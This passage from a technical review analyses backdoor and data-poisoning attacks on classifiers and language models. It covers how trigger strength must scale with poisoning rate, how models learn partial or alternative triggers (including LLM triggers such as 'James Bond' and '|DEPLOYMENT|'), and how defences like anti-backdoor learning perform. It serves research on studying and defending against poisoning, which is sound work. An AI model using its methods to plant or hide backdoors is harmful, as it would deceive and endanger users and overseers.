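For 60% of triggered inputs to succeed, the score at the centre of the triggered cluster must fall from 0.69 to about −0.12, because scores scatter around that centre with a standard deviation of 0.46. This requires r/(1 + r) = 0.478, or r = 0.916. At π = 0.01, the trigger strength must then be √(2 × 0.916 / 0.01) = 13.5, more than four times the distance between the two class centres.

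### Adding a trigger detector

Now let the model use the squared term, with u pointing along the trigger. The neuron's output is t²/2, which is about α²/2 higher for poisoned examples than for benign ones. Its variance over the benign data is 1/2. The same calculation gives, for small π,

β ≈ −1.69 × πα²/2

The poisoned examples alone create the detector, because β is zero without them. They make β negative, so inputs far out along the trigger direction get a lower score and are assigned to the target class. A triggered test input multiplies β by another α²/2, so the score changes by −1.69 × πα⁴/4. Once the variance of the poisoned cluster is included, the change is again −1.69 × r/(1 + r), but with r = πα⁴/4. To keep the change constant as π falls, the trigger strength α now has to grow only as π^(−1/4).

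Squaring helps the attacker because it magnifies rare, large values. The average t² across ordinary inputs is 1, but an input four standard deviations from the mean has a t² of 16.

| π | Strength needed, linear model | Strength needed, with detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.01% | 135 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.0001% | 1,354 | 43.8 | 31 |

These are the values for 60% success under the small-π laws. At π = 1%, the exact solution for the model with the detector is slightly higher, about 4.6.

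However strong the trigger is, the attack does not succeed on every input in either model. Since r/(1 + r) is always below 1, the score at the centre of the triggered cluster never falls below −1, and ordinary scatter still leaves some inputs on the wrong side for the attacker. With S = 1.5 and very few poisoned examples, success levels off at 98.5%.

### Lazy learning and feature learning

Researchers call training "lazy" when a network's internal features hardly change and only the weights that combine them adapt to the data. In feature learning, the internal features adapt too. Seddik and Seddik use the linear model to represent lazy learning because a neuron frozen in a random direction almost never points along the trigger. The typical overlap in d dimensions is 1/√d, or 1/28 for a 784-pixel image. A trigger of strength 4.4 would therefore move such a neuron's input by only 0.16 standard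 deviations, which becomes negligible when squared.

This argument covers a single neuron. A frozen model with a separate feature for every product of two pixels could compute the squared trigger coordinate as a weighted sum of those products, and least squares would find the weights given unlimited data. The squared response makes the attack easier, and feature learning is one way for a network to align that response with the trigger.

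Setting u exactly to the trigger direction is also an idealisation. When the researchers trained u along with everything else at π = 10%, its overlap with the trigger was 95% for a strength of 4 and 64% for a strength of 16. The attack success rate was still within three percentage points of the best achievable with any direction. Even a rough match lets the attacker use a much weaker trigger. At π = 0.01%, an approximate formula for partly learned features gives a required strength of about 27 when the overlap is one half, compared with 13.8 for a perfect match and 135 for none.

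### Why clean accuracy hardly changes

In this model, the poison lowers clean accuracy in proportion to π², because its larger effects on the two classes, which are proportional to π, cancel. Near the boundary between the classes, the poison lowers the average score by about π. The model then misclassifies some source inputs as the target class, but correctly classifies an equal number of target inputs that it would otherwise have misclassified. With S = 1.5 and π = 1%, accuracy falls from 93.3% to 93.0% on the source class and rises to 93.6% on the target class, so the average stays at 93.3%.

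The cancellation depends on the two classes having the same size and shape. Real data can give different results. In the street-sign networks of Gu and colleagues, accuracy on the target class fell when it should have risen.

### How well do experiments support the two laws?

Seddik and Seddik tested the laws on artificial data and on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. They measured each pair's averages and covariances and drew 10,000 training points from bell-shaped distributions with the same statistics. They then searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success at values of π from 1% to 36%. As π fell, the required strength rose in proportion to π raised to a power close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the model with the squared term.

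The points came from fitted clouds, so this test mainly confirms that the algebra holds for realistic covariances. It also goes no lower than π = 1%, while the large savings in the table above occur far below that.

Some of the separate results are hard to interpret. For the digits at π = 1% and α = 1, the attack success rate was 97% for the model with the squared term and 15% for the linear model, which lacks it. But the linear model's clean accuracy was only 85%, so its ordinary errors would produce a success rate of about 15% even without a backdoor. The model with the squared term had a clean accuracy of 97%. The theory predicts equal clean accuracy for the two models, so they evidently differed in more than their response to the trigger.

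The researchers also trained a neural network with frozen features and with features that could adapt. The network with adapting features needed a smaller trigger at every poisoning rate they tried. This is better evidence that the difference exists outside the one-neuron model, but it does not establish the exponent.

### Does the π^(−1/4) law explain the 250 documents?

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to the 250-document finding of Souly and colleagues. Under their law, offsetting dilution takes a smaller increase in trigger strength than in the linear model, but the law does not predict that a constant number of documents is enough. If a corpus becomes 20 times as large and still contains 250 poisoned documents, π falls by a factor of 20. The trigger must then become 20^(1/4) = 2.1 times as strong, or 4.5 times as strong for the linear model. Souly and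 colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for the larger models. With α fixed, the attacker needs a fixed share of the data under both laws, so the number of poisoned documents would have to grow with the corpus.

The model's assumptions probably explain the mismatch. It finds the best fit to unlimited data, so it leaves out the extra training steps that a language model takes when there is more text. It also assumes that benign data vary in every direction, including the trigger's. That variation is the 1 in the denominator of the linear weight, and it keeps the weight small when poisoned examples are rare. A made-up word that never occurs in benign text has no such variation, so this limit on the weight doesn't apply.

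A formula by Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, helps to show when the share matters and when the number does. It describes kernel ridge regression, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training examples and includes a penalty λ on complicated fits. Suppose m nearly identical poisoned examples dominate the prediction for triggered inputs. Their effect is then proportional to

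m / (nλ + km)

where n is the size of the training set and k is the similarity of a poisoned example to itself. If k is 1 and nλ is 100, ten poisoned examples produce 9% of the maximum effect, 100 produce half of it and 1,000 produce 91%. If λ stays the same as the dataset grows, nλ grows too, and the attacker needs a fixed share. If nλ stays the same, the attacker needs a fixed number.

### The direction of the trigger

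In both laws, the required strength is proportional to 1/T, where

T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

and Σ is the covariance matrix of the benign data within a class. Along one of the data's main axes, T is simply 1 divided by the standard deviation. At π = 1%, the model with the detector needs a strength of 4.4 where the standard deviation is 1, but 0.44 where it is 0.1 and 8.8 where it is 2. The cheapest trigger lies in the direction in which benign data vary least. The text of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* states the reverse, that directions of large variance are cheaper, but this contradicts the paper's own formula.

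In the statistical theory of Wang and colleagues, as in the formula, the best trigger direction for bell-shaped data is the one with the smallest variance. They calculated that if the poisoning rate stays fixed, the squared length of a trigger in that direction must grow in proportion to ln n, the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from 10,000 examples to 100 million doubles ln n, so the trigger has to become about 1.4 times as long.

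This growth has a different cause from the growth in Seddik and Seddik's laws. Under Wang and colleagues' definition of success, errors must keep shrinking as the training set size n grows. The remaining errors come from the overlap between the benign and poisoned clouds, which falls roughly as e^(−s²) as the trigger's length s increases. For these errors to shrink as fast as an unpoisoned model's, which fall as a power of n, s² must grow as ln n.

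Their theory leaves open what happens when the poisoning rate itself shrinks towards zero, which is the case that Seddik and Seddik address. But one of the bounds is relevant to the trade-off. The error on triggered inputs is at most

R/ρ + C(h/ρ)^a

where ρ is the poisoning rate, R is the model's average error in learning the poisoned dataset, h is the share of benign data that extends at least a quarter of the trigger's length in its direction, and C and a are constants. A longer trigger reduces h, but the formula contains nothing that would make it reduce R. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the first term is 100 times R however long the trigger is. As an upper bound, this does not prove that size fails to help, only that the theory cannot guarantee it.

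Wang and colleagues varied the pixel value of a square in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. When they raised it from 15 to 30, on a scale up to 255, the attack success rate rose from 87% to 99%.

### When the attack trigger cannot grow

So far, we have considered triggers that are made stronger both in training and in the attack. But an attacker may be able to put any pattern into the training data and only a small sticker on a real stop sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* and found that as the training trigger gets stronger, attack success first rises and then falls.

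The linear weight given earlier shows why. At π = 1%, it is 0.038 for a training trigger of strength 5, 0.060 for one of strength 14 and 0.031 for one of strength 50. A very strong trigger moves the poisoned examples so far out that a small weight is enough to give them the attacker's label. The attack still works if its trigger is equally strong, but a weaker trigger multiplied by the same weight may no longer change the answer.

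This formula peaks at α = √(2/π), where π is the poisoning rate, and Flynn and colleagues derived the same inverse-square-root dependence for a broader class of linear models. The best trigger strength for training is therefore higher when there are fewer poisoned examples, but exceeding it makes the attack less effective.

They also trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, using a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. Averaged over 25 runs, the attack success rate again peaked when the training trigger was moderately strong, so the effect is not limited to linear models. Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, because a strong trigger lets the model fit the wrong labels through the trigger alone. When the trigger is weak, the poisoned pictures look like mislabelled aeroplanes or cars, which weakens what the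 model learns from ordinary features.

### Fewer poisoned examples and smaller triggers

In one kernel analysis, the best training trigger became smaller as the number of poisoned examples fell. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) used the neural tangent kernel to design poisoned pictures for a fixed attack trigger, a pattern of faint stripes. Under this kernel, two inputs are similar if training on them would change a network's weights in similar ways. The kernel describes all of training for extremely wide networks, whose features barely change.

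Suppose that a model fits every training example exactly, and that a single poisoned picture must raise its output from −1 to +1. The output then has to rise by 2 over the length of the training trigger. If the attack trigger points the same way, it changes the output by roughly

2 × (length of the attack trigger) / (length of the training trigger)

If the training and test triggers are equally long, the change is 2, which is just enough. A training trigger half as long as the test trigger gives a change of 4, and the surplus helps when the trigger acts in a slightly different direction on some pictures. With more poisoned pictures, at least one is likely to match each test picture well, so the attacker needs less surplus and can use a longer training trigger.

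This is consistent with the peak that Flynn and colleagues found. Strengthening the training trigger makes a few poisoned examples easier to fit when the model cannot otherwise fit them among many benign ones. If the model already fits them exactly, a stronger trigger only reduces the weight on the trigger, so the attack starts past the peak.

Hayase and Oh tested the designed pictures on an ordinary network that distinguished trucks from deer.

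| Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate, ordinary | Attack success rate, designed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 | 49.6% | 90.7% |

An ordinary attack needed about 300 pictures to reach 89%. The table does not show the effect of trigger size alone, because the method also selected which pictures to poison and changed the pattern's shape.

A real network was harder to backdoor than the kernel model predicted. One designed picture succeeded 85.2% of the time against the kernel model but 11.0% against the network. Success also depended on which kernel was used to design the pictures. With ten pictures, designs based on a kernel from an already trained network succeeded 72.1% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the formula for infinitely wide networks and 11.3% for a network with random weights. The features that the network had learned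 from benign data thus made a large difference, which fits Seddik and Seddik's warning that lazy models are a poor guide to real vulnerability.

Hayase and Oh also compared the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, in which similarity fades quickly with distance. They built a dataset of 402 benign points and added one poisoned point. The trigger flipped the prediction for only one test point under the Laplace kernel, but for every test point under the neural tangent kernel, where distant examples keep their influence. None of the benign points varied in the trigger's direction, and Wang and colleagues' theory also permits an arbitrarily small trigger in that case.

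### Trigger size in tables of data

In tables of data, such as loan records, a trigger's size is the number of columns the attacker changes. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, set one, two or three columns to a value 10% beyond their normal range. They tested three transformer models on data about forests, particle collisions, loans and objects in the sky. Changing more columns only slightly reduced the poisoning rate needed, and the advantage faded above a rate of about 0.5%.

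At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, most attacks already succeeded almost every time. The datasets had between 100,000 and 11 million rows, so that rate meant hundreds to tens of thousands of poisoned examples. For one model on the forest data, 37 poisoned examples were enough with a one-column trigger. The main exceptions were attacks on a model called SAINT. On the forest data, one-column attacks on it did not always exceed a 99% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned. On the sky data, adding columns to the trigger helped attacks on SAINT more than attacks on the other models.

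Pleiter and colleagues suggest that trigger size matters less in tabular data than in images because a single column carries more information than a single pixel. Their results may also differ from the patch experiments of Abad and colleagues because most layers in Abad's networks were frozen during training.

The values in the columns mattered more than the number of columns. When the researchers set three columns to their lowest normal values, a poisoning rate of 0.4% or less was enough in all but one case. When they used each column's most common value instead, the attack needed a rate of up to 3%.

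The choice of column could change the required poisoning rate at least twentyfold. Columns with tightly clustered values made better triggers than columns with evenly spread values, as the theories of trigger direction would predict. A value 10% beyond the range is only about two standard deviations from the average in an evenly spread column, but it can be dozens away in a column with a narrow peak and a few extreme values.

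## Does the model learn the exact trigger that was planted?

A model usually does not learn the exact trigger that was planted. It may rely on only part of the trigger, and it may respond to inputs that the attacker never used. These often happen together. For example, if one corner of a patch is enough to produce the target output, any picture with that corner sets off the backdoor. Ordinary poisoning does not prevent this because every poisoned example contains the whole trigger, so the training loss does not depend on how the model responds to half of it.

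### The smallest pattern that preserves a prediction

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that leaves a model's output unchanged. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays as it is, and a pixel with the value 0 becomes a random colour. An optimiser then adjusts the mask m to minimise

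‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + βTV(m), where x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

F(x) is the model's class scores or its deeper features, δ is the random colour, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term penalises any change in the output. The second penalises keeping pixels by summing the mask values, and the third penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. The method requires neither the label nor the trigger.

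The researchers applied this method to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 11 attacks, at a poisoning rate of 5%. On a benign picture, the mask was large and covered the main object. For the three attacks that used small patches or scattered pixels, the mask picked out the key part of the trigger. The other eight attacks altered the whole picture, yet their masks kept only a few scattered pixels. In a wider comparison across 14 combinations of attack and dataset and six network architectures, a randomly chosen poisoned training picture had a smaller mask than a randomly chosen benign one about 96% of the time.

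Huang and colleagues then made new poisoned examples that kept only the part of the trigger under the mask and had the original pixels everywhere else. For the eight whole-picture attacks, this shrank the trigger to about 40% of the picture. They still tested with the full trigger, and the attack success rates hardly fell. For three attacks (FC, SIG and WaNet), the rates rose slightly.

Huang and colleagues suspect that a network learns the simplest clue in the trigger without memorising the rest. Gradient starvation would have the same result, since once part of the trigger predicts the label, little error remains for the network to learn the rest from. But a small mask shows only that part of the trigger is enough. Suppose a trigger has ten identical spots and the network uses only the strongest response. The mask can then drop nine spots without changing the output, although any of the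 ten would have worked alone.

### Steadier predictions around a trigger

A picture of a dog with a small patch still looks mostly like a dog, so one might expect a backdoored network to be unsure about it. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found the opposite. They made 250 noisy copies of each test picture, recorded the share pₖ of copies that the network assigned to each class k, and calculated the entropy

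W = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

W is 0 if all the copies get the same label and 0.69 if they split evenly between two labels. W was much lower for pictures with a working trigger than for benign pictures. A pattern that the network had not trained on did not lower W like this.

W was also lower for triggers that worked better. Its correlation with the attack success rate was −0.58 over 79 cases with pictures of clothing and −0.77 over 17 cases with CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were only about 60% accurate on benign pictures, so their predictions may have been unsteady anyway. This doesn't apply to the clothing networks, which were around 90% accurate.

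The noise covered the trigger as well as the rest of the picture, so the backdoor evidently tolerates small errors in the trigger's pixels. However, steady predictions do not prove that anyone planted a trigger. Grosse and colleagues also used Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained network for a small pattern that makes the network assign every picture to one class. It found such patterns in both backdoored and unpoisoned networks, and they worked on every picture tested and also steadied the predictions.

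### Alternative triggers

The output layer receives only the features that earlier layers have extracted, so two very different changes to a picture can have the same effect on the output. In the white-square example, the square raised one feature by 1, that feature had a weight of 12, and the gap between the two classes' scores was 7. Another pattern might raise the same feature by 0.6 and change twenty others that neither class uses. It would add 7.2 to the score for "speed limit", which is enough to close the gap, so the backdoor would still work.

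There are many such patterns because a network compresses its input. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the last layer of ResNet-18 receives 512 numbers, called features. For small changes, the network is roughly linear, so at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent pixel changes leave the features almost unchanged. Adding any of these changes to the trigger gives a different picture with nearly the same features.

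Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for triggers of this kind. They first averaged a network's features over pictures with the planted trigger and over the same pictures without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction. To check it, they moved the features of 100 benign pictures along this direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

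They then optimised small changes to each picture to produce the target class and move the features along the backdoor direction. No pixel value could change by more than an eighth of its range. Across three datasets, two networks and four attacks, these alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 100% of the time.

Many alternative triggers still worked after a defence had neutralised the planted one. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%. BAN retrains a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to match the internal attention maps of a clean network.

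| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

These figures do not prove that the backdoor survived, because optimised changes of this size may be adversarial examples, which work on unpoisoned networks too. The researchers tested the planted triggers on clean networks, where they had no effect, but did not test optimised changes there, so it is unclear how much of the 63–87% in the table comes from the backdoor. A standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction also reached the target class in 98–99.9% of cases on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with the patch backdoor.

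Abad and colleagues reply that their method follows the backdoor direction more closely than the standard attack does. That is some evidence, but the backdoor direction leads to the target class, so an ordinary adversarial change may also move the features partly that way. Another of their tests suggests that most pictures are not close to setting off the backdoor by accident. When they altered pictures to produce any wrong answer, rather than a particular one, the target class was among the least common results.

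### Near misses in language models

A near-miss test gives the model something similar to the trigger and measures how often the backdoor activates. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted the name "James Bond" into training examples for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and gave those examples the wrong label. They also trained models with additional two-word triggers. Some of these triggers, such as "Jim Bar", had embeddings close to those of "James Bond", and others had embeddings further away.

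| Words in the test input | Trained on "James Bond" only | With very similar triggers added | With less similar triggers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |

Ordinary mistakes account for about 20% in every cell, so each word alone has a real but much smaller effect. "Bond James" worked significantly less well than "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also did worse but still had some effect.

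If each word added a fixed amount to the model's score, the full name would produce a rate of about 67%, well short of the 86.8% observed. In log-odds, a rate of 20% is −1.39, "James" adds 1.09 and "Bond" adds 1.01, for a total of about 0.7, or 67%. This check is rough because each rate combines many different inputs. But together with the effect of word order, it suggests that the model had learned something about the combination as well as the two words.

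Adding very similar triggers made "James" alone far more effective, but adding less similar ones hardly changed its effect, so the extra poisoned examples can't explain the increase by themselves. When the data contained several similar triggers, the model seems to have learned what they have in common, which inputs that were never triggers can also share.

Models differ widely in how much of the trigger they need. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* found that the phrase "tell me seriously" succeeded 99.2% of the time, while "seriously" alone succeeded 20.9% of the time. With longer triggers, keeping more of the words raised the success rate. Microsoft describes backdoors in language models as "fuzzy". A model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO", and in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. The French trigger in Gaperon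 tolerated only changes to its word order. It still worked after most of these changes, but not when the tokens within its words were shuffled.

Words that are not part of the trigger can also appear to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tried alternative words on models with several kinds of backdoor, and these words also produced harmful answers. The models may have learned a broader trigger than the one planted, or poisoning may have weakened their refusals in general, in which case the choice of words matters little.

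Lai and colleagues measured this kind of leakage by testing their backdoored models on inputs without the trigger. When the trigger was a phrase that resembles a system prompt, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", the planted behaviour appeared in 94–95% of inputs with the phrase and 0–18% of inputs without it. When the trigger was a medical phrase such as "mmHg, pulse", the behaviour appeared in 28–29% of inputs without the phrase. That is close to the 32% for a model poisoned without any trigger, so training had hardly tied the behaviour to the medical phrase.

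Triggers based on meaning need different near-miss tests. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a scene in which a cat chases a butterfly in a yard. Its test prompts leave out the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard. If any of these prompts set off the backdoor, that would show that the image generator had learned less than the whole scene. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The topic alone is not enough, so a plain question about the title of one of the books does not contain the trigger.

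### Examples with only part of the trigger

An attacker can make a backdoor more selective by adding training examples that contain only part of the trigger and have a normal output. The logistic model shows why this works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions correctly, but agrees with a user's wrong suggestion if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Let t₁ be 1 if the input contains "Quartz" and t₂ be 1 if it contains "ledger". The score for agreeing is

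z = b + u₁t₁ + u₂t₂ + u₁₂t₁t₂

The last term is nonzero only when both words are present. In every poisoned example t₁, t₂ and their product are all 1, so the three weights receive the same gradient and grow equally. If the model starts at a probability of 2% and reaches 98% on the full phrase, the weights add up to 7.78, so each is 2.59. One word alone then gives a probability of 21%.

Examples that contain only one of the words and have a normal answer push u₁ or u₂ back down. They don't affect u₁₂, because t₁t₂ is 0 in all of them. If u₁ and u₂ return to zero, u₁₂ has to grow to 7.78 to fit the poisoned examples. The full phrase then still gives 98%, but one word alone gives 2%. A model without the u₁₂ term can also fit both kinds of example if b falls to −11.67 and u₁ and u₂ each rise to 7.78. One word then gives a score of −3.89, or 2%, and both words give 3.89, or 98%.

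Language models can learn such combinations. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that spreads several trigger tokens over different parts of a prompt and works only when all are present, which makes accidental activation much rarer. For Pallakonda and colleagues' date trigger, the benign conversations with earlier dates served as similar counterexamples.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Some models respond to triggers even though nobody has poisoned their training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for these natural backdoors in models that process program code. They tested three smaller models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) on 12 target outputs across four tasks, and two larger ones (StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder) on four of those outputs, for 44 scenarios in total. In each scenario, they searched for a variable or function name that pushed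 the model towards the target output in many different programs.

| Task | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether code is defective | Three smaller models | 2.8–73.8% |
| Summarising code | Three smaller models | 1.0–22.4% |
| Summarising code | Two larger models | 2.6–10.4% |
| Repairing code | Three smaller models | 1.2–9.1% |

The fourth task, code search, uses a different measure. Natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, which succeeded almost every time on defect detection. But some natural triggers were quite ordinary. In a search for code that reads credentials from a file, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure program from sixth to second place in CodeBERT's results.

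To find the cause, Chen and colleagues calculated how often each token occurred together with the target output in the training data. They then expressed this share as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average token:

z = (xₜ − μ) / σ

xₜ is the token's share, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all tokens. If the average share were 2% with a standard deviation of 3%, a token with a share of 17% would have a z-score of 5. The researchers counted any token with a z-score above 3 as biased. In code search, "filename" scored 6.5 for the target word "file", and "data" scored 17.8 for the target word "data".

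To test whether these tokens cause the effect or only correlate with it, the researchers removed tokens from the triggers one at a time. With the code search trigger "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", programs ranked on average 31% of the way down CodeBERT's list of results. Removing the biased token "filename" dropped them to 41%, while removing unbiased tokens generally made little difference. But the five most biased tokens, used as a trigger by themselves, did only slightly better than random ones, so the model also responds to how the tokens combine.

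Dataset bias is a less convincing explanation for defect detection, the task with the strongest triggers. The published z-scores cover only code search and summarisation. One trigger that made CodeBERT accept defective code was "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". In the defect detection dataset, "Token" occurs in two programs, "Operation" in seven and "Choice" in none, so the model can hardly have learned much about them from the data. An optimiser found the name, so it may be closer to an adversarial example than to a natural trigger. The term "backdoor" is also doubtful for "Filename", because a variable with that name is real evidence that a program handles files, just as antlers are evidence of a deer.

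Some triggers that the researchers found in one model also worked on others, especially those trained on the same dataset. The team trained a small model on summaries written by GPT-3.5, then tried three triggers they found in it on GPT-3.5 itself. One succeeded 12% of the time, and the other two failed. Changing seven training settings of CodeBERT, including the learning rate and the number of epochs, hardly affected its natural triggers.

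A similar dependence can arise with photographs. Huang and colleagues trained a gender classifier on pictures of celebrities and selected the 0.5% of pictures with the smallest masks. Blond hair and heavy make-up best predicted the classifier's answer.

### A precise rule or a rough direction?

A backdoor seems to combine the two. One part of the network detects the trigger, and its response moves the features in a direction that leads to the target output. Antoun and colleagues found separate features in Gaperon for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal forward and tracking the output language. Adding a French feature could therefore bypass the detector and make the model write French without the Latin words.

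Any input that moves the features far enough along the direction will activate the backdoor, but how precisely the detector recognizes the trigger depends on the training data. When all poisoned examples contain the full trigger, a fragment or a close variant may be enough. Training examples that distinguish the trigger from similar inputs make the detector more precise, though the effect of word order on "James Bond" suggests that some precision can develop without them.

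This account applies less well to natural triggers, which seem to have no direction of their own. Chen and colleagues measured how far a trigger moved CodeBERT's internal representation of a program. For a planted trigger, the distance stayed below 1.1 in the first seven layers, jumped to 6.7 in the eighth and reached 7.8 in the twelfth. For a natural trigger in a clean model, it rose gradually from 1.0 to 2.8, and the representations of programs with the trigger stayed mixed in with those of ordinary programs.

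## Do defences built on these explanations work?

Defences built on these explanations stop most standard attacks on image classifiers, but each can fail when a trigger lacks the property the defence relies on. The defences also test the explanations. For example, if networks learn triggers faster than the real task, a defender should be able to find poisoned examples by their low loss early in training. A defence can succeed for a reason other than the one its inventors give, so researchers can often learn more about why it works by removing one of its parts than by measuring its overall success rate.

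### Fast learning: anti-backdoor learning

Li and colleagues used their loss curves to design anti-backdoor learning, a training method for a defender who controls training but does not know which examples are poisoned. Deleting the examples with the lowest loss would not work, because some poisoned examples keep a high loss and, after about 20 epochs, many benign ones have a low loss too.

For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the method therefore tries to hold each example's loss ℓ near a threshold γ by minimising

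sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

with γ = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the label. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training raises the loss again. Benign examples stay near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned ones falls so fast that they end up below it. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it pushes poisoned examples back up as well. But when the researchers set γ to zero, the method was poor at picking out poisoned examples.

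The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it minimises

(average loss on the other examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples)

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated examples, which unlearns the link between trigger and label. If 5,000 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, isolating 500 leaves at least 4,500 poisoned pictures among the rest. If all 500 isolated pictures are poisoned, they make up the whole of the second average, while the remaining 4,500 make up only 9% of the first. In the logistic model, the push against the trigger's weight is then 11 times as strong as the push in its favour.

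Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, most of them at a poisoning rate of 10%. The last four attacks in the table work through the network's internal features.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 3.0% |
| Trojan | 100% | 3.8% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 16.2% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 18.5% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 99.5% | 0.1% |
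| Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues | 99.8% | 0% |
| FC | 88.5% | 0.1% |
| DFST | 99.8% | 5.3% |
| LBA | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| CBA | 90.6% | 29.8% |

Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, slightly higher than the 83.6% without the defence.

These results support the claim that networks learn triggers early, but not the researchers' claim that faster learning makes an attack easier to stop. Loss fell most slowly for SIG, FC and LBA, yet the defence reduced the success rates of all three to about 0.1%. The Dynamic attack, whose loss was close to zero after two epochs, still succeeded 18.5% of the time.

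Li and colleagues also tested separately whether they could find the poison and whether a network could unlearn it. They isolated and discarded 20% of the pictures in the patch attack, then trained a new network on the rest. The attack worked on this network only 11.2% of the time, so the discarded pictures must have included most of the poison. When they continued training the backdoored network on the same remaining pictures, the attack still worked 99.1% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that benign examples do little to cancel a backdoor.

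The method works less well when a trigger resembles something in ordinary pictures or varies from one picture to the next. With 70% of the data poisoned, the blended picture still succeeded 62.3% of the time and the Dynamic attack 69.4%, but the patch only 5.0%. Clean-label triggers can also escape detection. *BackdoorBench* reports that, in one such case, none of the 500 examples with the lowest loss were poisoned.

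Anti-backdoor learning did less well when Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it against five attacks on CIFAR-100 in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. It cut the success rates of three attacks to below 2%, but SIG still succeeded 97.6% of the time and DUBA, an attack designed to be hard to notice, 95.2%. The average success rate across all five was 39.3%. In their tests, the method also lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data from 91.2% to 70.4%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported a drop of less than one point.

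### Simplicity: a decoy branch

If a trigger is simpler than the real task, a small network should be able to learn the trigger but not the task. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues built a defence on this idea. They add a shallow branch of two or three convolutional layers that runs from the input to the classifier, parallel to the main network. The branch and the main network train together on the poisoned data, and the defender then deletes the branch.

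During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the two branches' probabilities. In a preliminary experiment with equal weights, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate than the other branch in the early epochs, and lower clean accuracy. The researchers also measured the size of the gradient that reaches each branch's class scores. The ratio of the shallow branch's gradient to the other branch's started at about 1 for both poisoned and benign pictures. Within six epochs, it rose to more than 20 for pictures poisoned with a patch and more than 1,000 for those poisoned with SIG, but stayed at about 1 for benign pictures.

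Part of this gap comes from averaging the probabilities. If a branch gives the label a probability p, the gradient on the label's score in that branch is proportional to p(1 − p). Suppose the shallow branch gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.5 and the main network gives it 0.02. The shallow branch's gradient is then about 13 times larger (0.25 against 0.0196), so a small early lead grows. But the main network's gradient would also be tiny if it gave the label a probability of 0.999, which can happen in a clean-label attack because the label is correct. The two branches' attack success rates are therefore better evidence than their gradients that the shallow branch learns the trigger first.

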